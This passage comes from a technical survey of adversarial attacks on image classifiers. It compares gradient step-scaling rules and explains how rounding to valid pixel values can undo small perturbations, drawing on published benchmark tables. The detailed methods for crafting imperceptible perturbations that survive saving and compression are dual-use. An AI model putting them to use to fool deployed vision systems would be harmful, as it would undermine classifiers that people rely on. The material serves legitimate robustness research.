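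The raw step also depends on the pixel scale. On the 0 to 1 scale, the same gradient is (1.02, −0.255, 0.051), so a raw step with a multiplier of 1 moves the first pixel by more than the full range from black to white. On the 0 to 255 scale, the same rule moves it by 0.004 of a grey level. The other rules avoid this problem because they set the step length directly.

*Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* (Liu and Tsang, 2020) introduces a fifth rule. Its attack, projected quantised gradient descent (PQGD), starts with peak scaling, multiplies the result by a whole number b and rounds each component to an integer. Components smaller than 1 in magnitude become +1 or −1, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes. With b = 4, the example gradient is scaled to (4, −1, 0.2) and then rounded to (4, −1, 1). With b = 1, the rule reduces to a sign step.

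PQGD multiplies the integers in the quantised gradient by a step size, which for MNIST is 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 2.55 grey levels. The resulting pixel changes may not be whole grey levels, so quantising the gradient doesn't guarantee a valid image.

### Which step gains most depends on the norm

The sign step raises the loss most for a given L-infinity size, which is why FGSM uses it. In the example, it raises the loss by 0.00520, 22% more than the peak-scaled step with the same largest pixel change.

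For a given L2 size, the step with the largest predicted rise is proportional to the gradient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the predicted rise is at most the L2 norm of the gradient times that of the step, and it equals this limit only when the two point in the same direction. The raw, L2-normalised and peak-scaled steps are all proportional to the gradient, so each gains 0.00413 per grey level of L2 distortion. The sign step gains only 0.00300 because it changes the third pixel as much as the first, although the first has 20 times as much influence.

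The difference in L2 size grows with the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, so a sign step of one grey level has an L2 size of about 388 grey levels, or 1.52 on the 0 to 1 scale. The L2 size of a peak-scaled step on the same image ranges from 1 grey level, if only one pixel value has a nonzero gradient, to 388, if all the gradient components have the same magnitude.

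As a rough typical case, suppose the gradient's components follow a bell curve around zero. The largest of the 150,528 components would be about 4.5 times their root-mean-square size, so the peak-scaled step would have an L2 length of about 86 grey levels. The sign step would raise the loss about 3.6 times as much, with 4.5 times the L2 distortion. To raise the loss by the same amount, peak scaling would need more steps but less distortion, as long as the loss stayed close to linear.

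Real gradients can be much more uneven than a bell curve. Liu and Tsang found that, for a network trained to resist attacks on MNIST, most gradient components would round to zero without their rule for small values. With a gradient like this, a peak-scaled step changes a few pixels noticeably and the rest hardly at all.

### Why raw gradients stall

Raw steps can become extremely small when the classifier is confident. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability of the right label, and its gradient with respect to the pixels has two factors:

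∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · d

Here d is a direction in pixel space. It compares how the pixels affect the wrong classes' scores, averaged with the classes' probabilities as weights, with how they affect the right class's score. The factor 1 − p changes the size of a raw step but not its direction.

This factor is 0.0001 at p = 0.9999 and 0.5 at p = 0.5, where a two-class classifier changes its answer. If d stays the same, a raw step is 5,000 times longer at the boundary than at the start. A multiplier large enough to get the attack moving would be far too large near the boundary.

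Sign steps, L2 normalisation and peak scaling all cancel the factor 1 − p, so their steps are the same size whether the loss is flat or steep. They fail only if the computed gradient is exactly zero, because then there is no direction to follow.

Liu and Tsang report that most raw gradient components on MNIST lie between 0.00001 and 0.0001, with pixels on the 0 to 1 scale. With a multiplier of 1, a pixel whose gradient is at the upper end of this range would need 39 steps to move by one grey level and 3,000 to use up the usual budget of 0.3.

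Stalling at the start mainly affects untargeted attacks. A targeted attack lowers −log p for the target label, whose probability is usually tiny at first, so the factor 1 − p is close to 1. Iterative LOTS also has no flat region at the start, because its squared-distance loss is steepest when the features are far from the target. Its raw gradients are still small because a single pixel has little effect on the features.

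### Why steps of fixed length overshoot

A pixel that moves by a fixed amount each step can't settle on a point. Suppose an attack works best with a pixel at 103.4, and the pixel starts at 100 and moves one grey level per step. It reaches 103, moves to 104, then keeps alternating between the two. A step proportional to the raw gradient shrinks as the gradient shrinks. If each step covers half the remaining distance, the pixel moves to 101.7, 102.55 and 102.98, approaching 103.4 without passing it.

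Peak scaling has the same weakness as the sign step. The most affected pixel still moves by a full grey level, no matter how small the whole gradient becomes.

In *Adapting Step-size*, Tao, Bao and colleagues (2023) describe the sign step as ordinary gradient ascent with an unusual choice of step sizes. Taking the sign of a component is the same as dividing it by its magnitude, so the pixels with the weakest gradients get the largest multipliers. Tao and colleagues note that the usual convergence proofs don't cover this rule, even for simple functions with a single peak.

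AdaI-FGM instead divides each component of the gradient by the root mean square of that pixel's gradients so far. Suppose a pixel's gradient is 0.004 in the first two steps and 0.0004 in the third. A sign step would still move the pixel the full distance, but the root mean square is now 0.0033, so AdaI-FGM moves it only 12% as far. AdaI-FGM also divides every step by the square root of the step number.

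Tao and colleagues prove convergence for a version with momentum, which adds part of the previous movement to each new step. The proof assumes a concave loss, which neural networks generally don't have, so it makes the method more plausible but doesn't guarantee that an attack on a network will converge.

However, an attack can stop as soon as the classifier gives the desired answer, even if it hasn't converged. If it tests for success after every step, it overshoots by at most one step, because the previous image still failed. With peak scaling, that last step changes no pixel by more than one grey level.

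Over k steps, each pixel moves by at most k grey levels, as in iterative LOTS, but many pixels have a tighter limit. For example, a pixel whose gradient never exceeds 5% of the largest one moves by at most 5 grey levels in 100 steps. Limiting the movement per step also slows the attack, since changing any pixel by 12 grey levels takes at least 12 steps.

Stopping early removes only the overshoot, not the unneeded changes from a roundabout route.

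### Growing steps and early stopping

In *PGD-Imp*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured how much early stopping and the step schedule each contribute. Their attack uses sign steps that grow steadily from almost zero and add up to the budget. It rounds a copy of the image after each step and stops when the copy fools the classifier. The next table gives their results for a budget of 2 grey levels, with L2 on the 0 to 1 scale.

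| Attack | Average number of steps | Success | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with fixed steps | 100 | 100% | 2.44 |
| PGD with growing steps | 100 | 99.9% | 1.75 |
| PGD with fixed steps and early stopping | 9.9 | 100% | 1.60 |
| PGD with growing steps and early stopping | 56.3 | 99.9% | 0.86 |

Either change alone reduces distortion by about a third, and together they reduce it by almost two thirds. Increasing PGD's steps from 10 to 100 lowered L2 distortion only from 2.53 to 2.44.

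A second test kept early stopping and varied the step-size schedule, with a budget of 8 grey levels spread over up to 100 steps. The L2 was 0.89 with growing steps, 0.96 with equal steps and 1.03 with shrinking steps. The equal steps were only 0.08 of a grey level long, so most of the benefit seems to come from short steps and early stopping rather than the schedule.

Shrinking steps did worst, although they are the usual remedy for overshoot. The nearest boundary was often only about one grey level away. A schedule that starts with its longest steps can pass such a close boundary early, while one that starts with short steps approaches it gradually.

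### AdvAD and the price of finer steps

*AdvAD* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the steps by a different method. It uses the mathematics of diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in many small stages, but it needs no network besides the one under attack. It mixes the original image with random noise, then removes the noise along a fixed path that would lead back to the original. At each stage, it uses the classifier's gradient to alter the noise slightly, so the path ends at an adversarial image instead. The final perturbation is a sum of these alterations, with weights that fall towards zero.

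AdvAD also uses a different loss, log(1 − p), where p is again the probability of the right label. Its gradient is

∇ log(1 − p) = p · d

with the same direction d as in cross-entropy. Only the factor in front differs. At p = 0.9999, cross-entropy has a factor of 0.0001 and AdvAD's loss has 0.9999. At p = 0.1, the factors are 0.9 and 0.1. AdvAD therefore pushes hardest while the classifier is confident and eases off once the attack is succeeding. An attack that took the sign or applied peak scaling would gain nothing from this change of loss, because either rule cancels the factor.

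Li and colleagues varied the number of steps in attacks on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. The table shows the L2 distortion on the 0 to 1 scale and the success rates. Its last column is the unweighted average for three other networks, whose gradients the attack did not use.

| Attack | Mean L2 | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on three other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvAD, 10 steps | 7.21 | 100% | 41.6% |
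| AdvAD, 100 steps | 1.97 | 100% | 22.8% |
| AdvAD, 1,000 steps | 1.06 | 99.7% | 18.7% |
| PGD | 8.17 | 98.6% | 38.0% |

Taking more steps made the perturbation much smaller with almost no loss of success on ResNet-50. But the attack's success on other networks, known as transfer, fell by more than half. An image that barely crosses one network's decision boundary may not cross another network's if that boundary lies slightly further away.

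The finer steps also take longer. AdvAD with 1,000 steps ran for 2,201 seconds against ResNet-50, while PGD took 25. PGD-Imp, which uses growing sign steps with early stopping, reached an L2 of 0.89 in 57 seconds on the same type of graphics card. On this network, it did slightly better than the diffusion-based AdvAD in much less time.

### Replacing the sign with a scaled gradient

Several attacks keep the relative sizes of the gradient components, which are lost when an attack uses only their signs. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult introduced a single-step version, the fast gradient value method, in 2016. It replaces the gradient's signs in FGSM with its values. Later studies of iterated versions found different results depending on whether they measured success on the attacked network or transfer to other networks.

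Liu and Tsang tested each attack only on the network it targeted, and these networks had been trained to resist attacks. With many steps, PQGD had little or no advantage over PGD. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. On the MNIST network, average accuracy was 92.79% after 200 steps of PGD and 92.33% after PQGD with b = 200. On CIFAR-10, with 100 steps and a budget of 8 grey levels, it was 45.31% for PGD and 45.32% for PQGD.

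PQGD's advantage over PGD was larger with few steps. On another MNIST network, accuracy after 20 steps was 94.26% under PGD and 88.89% under PQGD with b = 1,000. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16 grey levels, accuracy after 10 steps was 28.98% under PGD and 24.91% under PQGD, but by 40 steps the two attacks performed about equally well.

These results may reflect the length of the steps more than their proportions. On MNIST, the budget lets each pixel move by 0.3 in either direction, and PGD starts from a random point in that range. With steps of 0.01, a pixel that starts at the wrong end needs 60 steps to reach the other end and covers only a third of the distance in 20. PQGD multiplies the strongest components by up to 1,000, so it can move those pixels across the whole range in a single step. PGD needed about 60 steps to match PQGD's result after 20, which fits this explanation. A fairer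 test would give PGD longer steps too.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) focused mainly on transfer in *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack*. In existing attacks that accumulate gradients over several steps and then apply the sign, they replaced the sign with multiplication by a fixed factor. These attacks first divide each new gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute components, so the steps don't stall when the loss is flat. Yuan and colleagues chose the factor by trying values on separate images.

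The next table shows some of their results alongside those of Tao and colleagues for AdaI-FGM. Each cell gives the success rate with the sign, then the rate without it. The transfer figures are unweighted averages over networks with ordinary training. The budget is 8 grey levels for CIFAR-10 and 16 for ImageNet.

| Study and task | Attacked network | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, CIFAR-10, untargeted | 99.1% → 99.8% | 85.8% → 89.6% |
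| Yuan and colleagues, CIFAR-10, random target | 82.6% → 90.5% | 42.1% → 49.8% |
| Yuan and colleagues, ImageNet, untargeted | 98.3% → 98.6% | 79.4% → 81.8% |
| Tao and colleagues, ImageNet, untargeted | 99.2% → 99.6% | 24.0% → 47.3% |

In the untargeted tests, the sign-based attacks already fooled the attacked network almost every time, so scaling the gradient could improve little on them. Only the targeted test shows a clear gain against the attacked network. Most of the benefit is in transfer, when images made to fool one network are used against others.

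The gains that Yuan and colleagues found came with less distortion, so larger perturbations can't explain them. In the ImageNet test, the root-mean-square change fell from 11.1 to 9.7 grey levels per pixel. The scaled attack was also faster. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, 8 steps with the scaling factor gave a higher success rate than 10 steps with the gradient's sign on all 11 networks.

Yuan and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, based on earlier evidence that perturbations transfer better when their pixels interact less, meaning that the effect of changing one pixel depends less on changes to the others. Their proof treats taking the sign as multiplying the whole gradient by a large number. This leaves out the change in direction, which is what they criticise about the sign, so the proof is about the length of the step. Their measurements on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images are better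 evidence, and these showed weaker interactions between pixels without the sign.

Another of their experiments shows that the two goals can conflict. They trained a small network to choose a factor for each image and step. When they trained it on only one classifier, it learned to make the factor as large as possible, which raised success on that classifier but greatly reduced transfer. They therefore used one classifier to compute the gradient and another to evaluate the result. The average factor was then close to the 8 they had found by hand for CIFAR-10, and the success rates were similar.

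The near-doubling of transfer in Tao and colleagues' study is harder to interpret. They tried seven step sizes for AdaI-FGM, but the sign-based attack took 10 steps, each fixed at a tenth of the budget. In that attack, a pixel's change reaches the full budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. AdaI-FGM doesn't have this restriction, so it may have produced larger perturbations. Tao and colleagues report success rates but not average distortion.

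The comparison with MI-FGSM, which keeps the sign but applies it to an accumulated gradient, also suggests that the sign is not the main obstacle to transfer. Averaged over the same pairs of networks, MI-FGSM's transfer rate was 48.1%, slightly above AdaI-FGM's 47.3%. Against networks trained to resist attacks, the rates were 15.2% for MI-FGSM and 10.9% for AdaI-FGM. Information from earlier steps seems to matter more for transfer than whether the attack takes the sign.

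None of these studies tested the rule used in iterative LOTS, which is peak scaling with a unit of one grey level. They support keeping the gradient's proportions in general, but they can't show how much peak scaling contributes.

### Why equal norms can look different

A norm reduces a perturbation to one number and ignores where the changes are. A sign step of one grey level on a 224 by 224 colour image has an L2 size of 388 grey levels, and few people would see it. Raising a single black pixel by 224 grey levels in each of its three colours has exactly the same L2 size but leaves a visible, near-white dot.

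The L-infinity norm detects the dot but misses other differences. Brightening the whole image by 8 grey levels has the same L-infinity and L2 norms as raising and lowering alternate pixels by 8, as long as no pixel reaches black or white. Brightening looks like a slight change of exposure, while the alternating pattern adds a fine grain that can show on a plain wall.

PerC-AL and SSAH, two attacks in the PGD-Imp tests on ResNet-50, show the same problem in practice. According to *DASH* (2025), PerC-AL adds a measure of perceived colour difference to its loss, and SSAH penalises changes to the broad, slowly varying parts of an image. LPIPS measures image similarity using a neural network's features, with lower values for more similar images.

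| Attack | L2, 0 to 1 scale | L-infinity, 0 to 1 scale | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerC-AL | 2.05 | 0.131 | 0.9894 | 0.0029 |
| SSAH | 2.65 | 0.033 | 0.9911 | 0.0021 |

PerC-AL changed the images less than SSAH when measured by the L2 norm, but SSAH changed them less on the other three measures. All four are computed scores, so they don't measure which images people would find more convincing.

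The scaling rule affects how the changes are distributed across the image. In a patch of plain sky, the gradient may alternate between +0.0001 and −0.0001 from one pixel to the next. If the largest component elsewhere in the image is 0.004, peak scaling moves the sky pixels by only 0.025 of a grey level per step. A sign step moves them all by a full grey level, so the faint pattern in the gradient becomes uniform grain in the image. Steps proportional to the gradient leave the sky almost untouched, but they concentrate the perturbation on fewer pixels, which may then change enough to be noticeable.

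Grain of this kind has a high spatial frequency, meaning it varies over short distances. *MANI-Pure* (2025) compared the frequency content of clean and attacked images and found that common attacks concentrate their perturbations at high frequencies. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that low-frequency perturbations mostly appear as patches of false colour, while medium and high frequencies produce textures that are harder to see. People seem to be more sensitive to low frequencies.

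Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026) describes IFAP, an attack that Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda published in December 2025. IFAP also scales the gradient, but by frequency instead of by pixel. It computes a perturbation from the classifier's gradients, converts it into spatial frequencies and adjusts their strengths to follow the frequency profile of the original image. Yoshida and Okuda argue that keeping the norm small is not enough, because noise that doesn't match the image's textures looks unnatural and is easy for a filter to detect.

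According to Doshisha University, IFAP's images resembled the originals more closely in structure and texture than those of existing attacks, and still fooled a wide range of networks. The perturbations also survived JPEG compression and blurring better. Yoshida and Okuda designed one of the measures themselves. It compares the frequency profiles of the perturbation and the image, which the attack forces to match, so a high score is unsurprising. The resistance to compression and blurring is stronger evidence because the attack doesn't directly enforce it.

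Matching the image's frequencies may not always make a perturbation harder to see. Most photographs contain far more low-frequency than high-frequency content, so a matching perturbation has more of its strength at the frequencies people seem most sensitive to. The picture's detail may hide the perturbation, but showing how often this happens would require a test with human viewers.

In PGD-Imp, Li and colleagues argue that an attack needs no model of human vision if its perturbation is small enough. Their attack on ResNet-50 had an SSIM of 0.9988 and an LPIPS of 0.0003, both better than those of PerC-AL and SSAH. The largest change to any pixel value in an image averaged about one grey level. If the images measured 224 by 224, as in the AdvAD tests, the perturbation's L2 norm of 0.89 means that about a third of the pixel values changed.

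At that size, the pattern of the perturbation hardly matters to a viewer. This argument is strongest for white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the decision boundary and can stop just past it. An attack that has to fool other networks or survive compression usually needs a larger perturbation, so the pattern matters again.

Li and colleagues went furthest in shrinking perturbations with AdvAD-X, a variant of AdvAD. It skips the classifier's guidance whenever the predicted final image already fools the classifier, and weakens that guidance in regions that matter little to the classifier's decision. It fooled ResNet-50 on every image, with an L2 perturbation of 0.34. The largest change in each image averaged 0.002 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about half a grey level. Because rounding erases changes smaller than half a grey level, they tested AdvAD-X on unrounded images.

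## What rounding does to a small perturbation

Rounding to the nearest whole number removes any change smaller than half a grey level. Every pixel value in the original image is a whole number, so rounding the changed value has the same effect as rounding the change. If an attack moves a pixel from 120 to 120.4, rounding returns it to 120. If the attack moves it to 120.6, rounding gives 121, which increases the change by two thirds, from 0.6 to 1.

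FGSM shows this most clearly because it moves every pixel by the same amount, ε. On a 299 by 299 colour image, rounding has the following effect, with all figures in grey levels:

| ε | Change per pixel after rounding | L2 before rounding | L2 after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 207 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 311 | 518 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 725 | 518 |
| 1.6 | 2 | 829 | 1,036 |

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, tested the effect of rounding on attacks against ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, with ε between 0 and 1 grey level. After rounding, every attack with ε below 0.5 gave back the original photograph. Every attack with ε above 0.5 produced the same image as ε = 1, and almost all of these images fooled the network. An attacker who needs to change pixels by only 0.3 of a grey level therefore has to change them by a full level.

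### The usual approximation and why it fails

Most attacks move different pixels by different amounts, so Bonnet and colleagues treat the perturbation as a random vector with n entries, one for each pixel value, and an L2 norm of ρ grey levels. The vector is equally likely to point in any direction. Zhang and colleagues had published the same calculation a year earlier for pixels on the 0 to 1 scale.

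The usual approximation in signal processing treats the rounding error q as independent noise, spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Its mean is then 0 and its mean square is 1/12. If u is a pixel's change before rounding, the change afterwards is u + q, and its square is u² + 2uq + q². The middle term averages to zero, so the expected squared distortion over all n values is

E(D²) = ρ² + n/12

When ρ is zero, the attack has changed nothing and rounding leaves the valid image as it was, so the distortion is zero. But according to this formula, rounding always increases the distortion. For a 299 by 299 colour image, n/12 is 22,350, so the formula predicts an L2 norm of 150 grey levels, or 0.59 on the 0 to 1 scale, even when ρ is zero.

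The rounding error e depends on the change u, so it is a mistake to treat them as independent. When u is smaller than half a grey level, e is exactly −u. The squared change after rounding, (u + e)² = u² + 2ue + e², is then u² − 2u² + u² = 0.

The correct calculation counts how many pixels cross each threshold. A pixel ends up at least one level from its original value if |u| exceeds 0.5, at least two levels if |u| exceeds 1.5, and so on. Its expected squared change is

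P(|u| > 0.5) + 3·P(|u| > 1.5) + 5·P(|u| > 2.5) + …

The factors 1, 3 and 5 are the differences between the consecutive squares 0, 1, 4 and 9. Bonnet and colleagues derive the probabilities from the geometry of a sphere in n dimensions. When n is large, the entries closely follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of ρ/√n, which is the root-mean-square (RMS) change per pixel.

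The table applies this bell curve to five perturbations. The last column estimates how much of the intended change in the loss remains after rounding, assuming the perturbation is proportional to the gradient and the loss is nearly linear.

| RMS change before rounding | Pixels still changed | RMS change after rounding | RMS change predicted by n/12 | Effect on the loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
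| 0.10 | almost none | 0.001 | 0.31 | 0% |
| 0.20 | 1.2% | 0.11 | 0.35 | 18% |
| 0.28 | 7.4% | 0.27 | 0.40 | 58% |
| 0.40 | 21% | 0.46 | 0.49 | 92% |
| 1.00 | 62% | 1.04 | 1.04 | 100% |

For an RMS change of one grey level, the approximation is accurate. For 0.1, it is wrong by a factor of several hundred.

Bonnet and colleagues report that, for 299 by 299 colour images, rounding makes the perturbation smaller on average when ρ²/n is below about 0.08, and larger above that. This threshold corresponds to an RMS change of 0.28 grey levels (the square root of 0.08), or an L2 norm of about 0.57 on the 0 to 1 scale.

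Rounding a perturbation at the turning point leaves its size about the same but removes about 40% of its effect. Rounding replaces small changes spread over the whole image with full-level changes to about one pixel in 13, and much of the resulting distortion no longer follows the gradient.

AdvAD-X's perturbations fall below the turning point. Their L2 norm of 0.34 corresponds to an RMS change of 0.22 grey levels, assuming the images were 224 by 224 pixels.

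### Where real perturbations depart from the model

The perturbation's direction is random in the model, but an attack computes it from the gradient. This difference affects rounding when the pixel changes from the gradient step don't follow a bell curve.

FGSM is an extreme case because all its changes have the same size. At ε = 0.4, rounding erases the perturbation completely, because no pixel changes by as much as 0.5. The model instead predicts that rounding will slightly increase the RMS change, because 0.4 is above the turning point. In a random perturbation with the same RMS change, about a fifth of the pixels change by at least 0.5.

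Uneven gradients have the opposite effect. Suppose an attack changes 1% of the pixels by 2 grey levels and the rest by 0.1. The RMS change is 0.22, and under the model, a random perturbation of this size would keep 29% of its effect on the loss after rounding. Here, rounding removes the small changes but keeps the large ones, so if the changes are proportional to the gradient, 80% of the effect remains.

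Peak-scaled steps can produce such perturbations when the gradient is as uneven as those Liu and Tsang found on MNIST. An attacker therefore can't tell from the RMS alone whether a perturbation will survive rounding. The attacker also needs to know how much of the effect comes from pixels that move by more than half a level.

### Large perturbations can fail too

The model predicts the size of the rounded perturbation but not how the classifier will label the rounded image. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes, or that keeps reducing distortion afterwards, ends just past the decision boundary. A slight rounding error can then push the image back into the region of the true class, which Zhang and colleagues describe as sometimes happening with iterative attacks.

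Both problems appear in a study by Bonnet and colleagues. They attacked four photographs with the L2 version of PGD, first on an ordinary ResNet-50 and then on a version trained to resist attacks, and saved each result as a PNG file. On the ordinary network, the rounded images had RMS changes of 0.23 to 0.33 grey levels, and all four were again classified correctly. On the resistant network, the RMS changes were 7 to 12 grey levels, yet three of the four images were still classified correctly after rounding.

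Rounding can't have erased a perturbation of 7 grey levels, because it would change the RMS figure only from 7 to 7.006 by the n/12 formula, which is accurate at this size. The images must have been so close to the boundary that even this small change mattered. Bonnet and colleagues picked these photographs as some of their worst cases, so three out of four is not a typical failure rate.

If the rounding error were equally likely to help or harm the attack, rounding would return about half of the images lying exactly on a flat boundary to their original label. In practice the error often favours the original label, because rounding cancels any change smaller than half a level, and the attack made those changes to move the image away from that label. Thousands of small cancellations can add up, even if other pixels have moved a long way.

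### The discretization problem in 35 methods and 20 tools

An adversarial example can fail once its pixel values are rounded, which is called the discretization problem. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) made the first comprehensive study of it in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, and Bu, Zhao and colleagues published a revised journal version in 2021. They credit Carlini and Wagner with the term.

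Bu and colleagues separate a classifier into two parts. A normaliser T converts a valid image into the numbers the network uses, and the network g assigns a label to these numbers. The attack produces an input v with fractional pixel values, and a reverse conversion T⁻¹ rounds v to a valid image. The problem occurs when

g(T(T⁻¹(v))) ≠ g(v)

Saving and reloading the image changes its predicted label. Bu and colleagues found several questions on GitHub from people whose adversarial images had stopped working once they saved them as ordinary files.

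The study has a theoretical and an experimental part. In the theoretical part, Bu and colleagues examined 25 published methods that search for adversarial examples and 10 verification methods, which try to prove that none exist within a given distance. For each method, they asked whether it works with whole-number pixels and, if not, whether it deals with rounding another way.

In the 2019 version, only BIM worked with whole numbers throughout. Five other methods, including FGSM and Carlini and Wagner's attack, took rounding into account. The remaining 29 did not, and 23 of those had no setting that would easily avoid the problem. The journal version moves one verification method to the whole-number group and changes 29 to 28 in one passage, but its abstract still gives 29.

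Bu and colleagues ran 20 publicly available tools with their default settings. The ImageNet tests used 100 photographs that four standard networks all classified correctly, one from each of 100 randomly chosen classes. The MNIST tests used between 20 and 10,000 digits, depending on the tool's speed. They counted successes before and after rounding, and defined the gap as the share of successes that rounding destroyed. The table shows 11 of the 20 tools.

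| Tool | How it works | Images | Success before rounding | Success after rounding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | Sign steps | ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| FGSM | One sign step | MNIST | 98.61% | 98.58% | 0.03% |
| GenAttack | Genetic algorithm | ImageNet | 100% | 91% | 9% |
| L-BFGS | Minimises distortion | ImageNet | 100% | 77% | 23% |
| NES-PGD | Estimates gradients from queries | ImageNet | 100% | 53% | 47% |
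| DBA | Moves towards the original along the boundary | ImageNet | 100% | 28% | 72% |
| DeepFool | Steps to the nearest boundary | ImageNet | 100% | 23% | 77% |
| Bandits | Estimates gradients from queries | ImageNet | 94% | 11% | 88% |
| ZOO | Estimates gradients from queries | ImageNet | 58% | 6% | 90% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | Minimises distortion | ImageNet | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| MIPVerify | Verification | MNIST | 42% | 0% | 100% |

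Fourteen of the 20 tools had a gap. It exceeded 50% for eight of them and 70% for six. FGSM and two verification tools had gaps under 3%, so the problem was substantial for the other 11.

If a verification tool proves that no image in the continuous set fools the network, the proof also covers every valid image in that set, so rounding doesn't weaken it. But if the tool finds a counterexample, that image may have fractional pixels, and there may be no valid image nearby that fools the network. None of MIPVerify's counterexamples still fooled the network after rounding.

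Bu and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the tools, because the tools attacked different networks in different settings. With 100 photographs, the 10% figure for Carlini and Wagner's attack is only 10 images. The results also depend on how the tools round. The journal version describes the default as rounding down, but the appendix of the 2019 version lists maximum errors of about half a grey level for most of the tools it covers, which fits rounding to the nearest integer. If the tools rounded down, 120.9 would become 120 and 119.9 would become 119, so there would be no half-level threshold.

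### What happened when the settings changed

Bu and colleagues also changed the tools' settings, and these tests are better evidence of causes than the overall count. FGSM's small gap came from its default ε of 0.3, or 76.5 grey levels. When they set ε to exactly 76 grey levels, the gap disappeared.

Foolbox, a widely used collection of attacks, adds a step to BIM that searches between the original image and the adversarial one for the point where the label changes. Turning this search on, with the other settings unchanged, raised BIM's gap from 0 to 90%. The search shrinks the perturbation to fractional values and leaves the image right at the boundary, with no margin for error.

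Carlini and Wagner's attack has a confidence setting that makes it continue past the decision boundary. At the default of zero, the perturbation had an RMS size of about 0.31 grey levels, close to the turning point in Bonnet and colleagues' model, and 10% of the images remained adversarial after rounding. At higher confidence settings, 99% remained adversarial when the RMS size doubled to 0.62, and all of them did at 0.91. Raising the confidence increases both the perturbation and the margin, so this test can't separate their effects.

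Other tools improved less or needed many more queries. Keeping NES-PGD's steps to whole grey levels, with a slightly smaller budget, raised its success after rounding from 53% to 73%, but the average number of classifier queries rose from about 12,500 to 214,600. For DeepFool, a setting that nearly tripled the mean squared perturbation raised success only from 23% to 24%. Of the nine tools that Bu and colleagues tried to improve in this way, only three did better.

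### How rounding can "slightly degrade" an attack that mostly fails

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner wrote that rounding "will slightly degrade the quality of the adversarial example". Bu and colleagues found that only a tenth of that attack's images still worked after rounding. Both can be true because they concern different procedures and different measures.

Carlini and Wagner were writing about image quality. After rounding, they searched for single-pixel changes that would restore a lost label, and they counted successes only after this search. Bu and colleagues ran the public ImageNet tool without the search. They also got a version with the search from Carlini and tested it on MNIST, where 22.89% of the images remained adversarial after rounding without the search and 99.67% with it. The mean squared perturbation was almost the same, at 0.00457 without the search and 0.0046 with it, so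 the repaired images were only slightly worse, as Carlini and Wagner had said.

The MNIST result also shows that rounding can undo an attack even when the overall perturbation is large. A mean square of 0.00457 corresponds to an RMS change of about 17 grey levels, roughly 60 times the typical rounding error, yet rounding undid three quarters of the attacks. This is likely because most of a digit's image is plain background. If the attack changes many background pixels by less than half a level, rounding removes all those changes at once, and an attack with no margin can fail without them.

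An attacker can also accept more distortion so that fewer attacks fail after rounding. Zhang and colleagues ran attacks with several settings for each image and averaged the distortion of the successful results. The table gives the mean L2 distortion on the 0 to 1 scale for attacks limited to about 100 gradient computations per run, with success rates in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST, unrounded | MNIST, rounded | ImageNet, unrounded | ImageNet, rounded |
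|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 version | 1.70 (100%) | 1.74 (100%) | 1.11 (95%) | 1.85 (100%) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.93 (100%) | 1.94 (100%) | 1.37 (100%) | 1.70 (100%) |

Rounding added almost no distortion on MNIST but raised PGD's mean distortion by two thirds on ImageNet. The n/12 term explains part of this difference. It corresponds to an L2 norm of 0.03 for an MNIST digit and 0.59 for a 299 by 299 photograph. ImageNet attacks also need much smaller changes per pixel, so more of their changes fall below half a level.

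Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded on every ImageNet photograph here after rounding, compared with 10% in the survey. The shorter search probably explains much of the difference. It left the unrounded images with an L2 distortion of 1.37, about twice that in Bu and colleagues' test, and so probably further past the boundary. The better an attack minimises distortion on continuous pixels, the more its success rate can fall when the image is saved.

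### Evidence from newer models

No study seems to have repeated Bu and colleagues' survey on classifiers from 2025 or 2026. The half-level threshold depends only on the file format, so it applies to new networks too. The share of attacks that fail may differ, because it depends on how large a perturbation the network requires and how far past the boundary the attack goes. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2024, when *DMS* proposed a form of gradient-aware rounding to keep adversarial images effective when they are saved.

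The closest recent evidence comes from a defence that rounds images much more coarsely than an 8-bit file does. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reduces each image to a few brightness levels before passing it to a vision foundation model, a large network trained for general use on images. In six worked examples, using 20 levels barely affected the attacks. The model's confidence in the wrong label typically did not fall, and the largest drop was about 9%. Using six levels weakened the attacks only partly. With three levels, the model classified all six attacked images correctly, with more than 83% confidence.

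The twenty allowed values are about 13 grey levels apart, so ordinary rounding would erase any change below about 6.7 grey levels in a pixel that started on one of them. But this defence uses Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error to its neighbours. If an attack brightens an area slightly, the dithered area contains a few more bright pixels, and part of the perturbation remains. Ordinary rounding when saving an image discards each pixel's error, so small changes to neighbouring pixels can't add up in this way.

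## When to round during the attack

An attack that takes fractional steps can handle rounding in four ways. It can round its image once, after the last step. It can round after every step and continue from either the rounded image or the fractional one, which are two separate designs. It can also lengthen or shorten each step so that rounding does less damage.

| Design | Starting point and gradient for the next step | Main way to fail |
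|---|---|---|
| Final rounding | Fractional image | Rounding undoes the attack when no steps remain |
| Overwriting | Rounded image | Rounding erases or distorts each small step |
| Overwriting with adapted steps | Rounded image | The adapted step goes further than the gradient can be trusted |
| Separate working copy | Fractional image | The gradient ignores the rounding error in the output image |

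### Rounding once at the end

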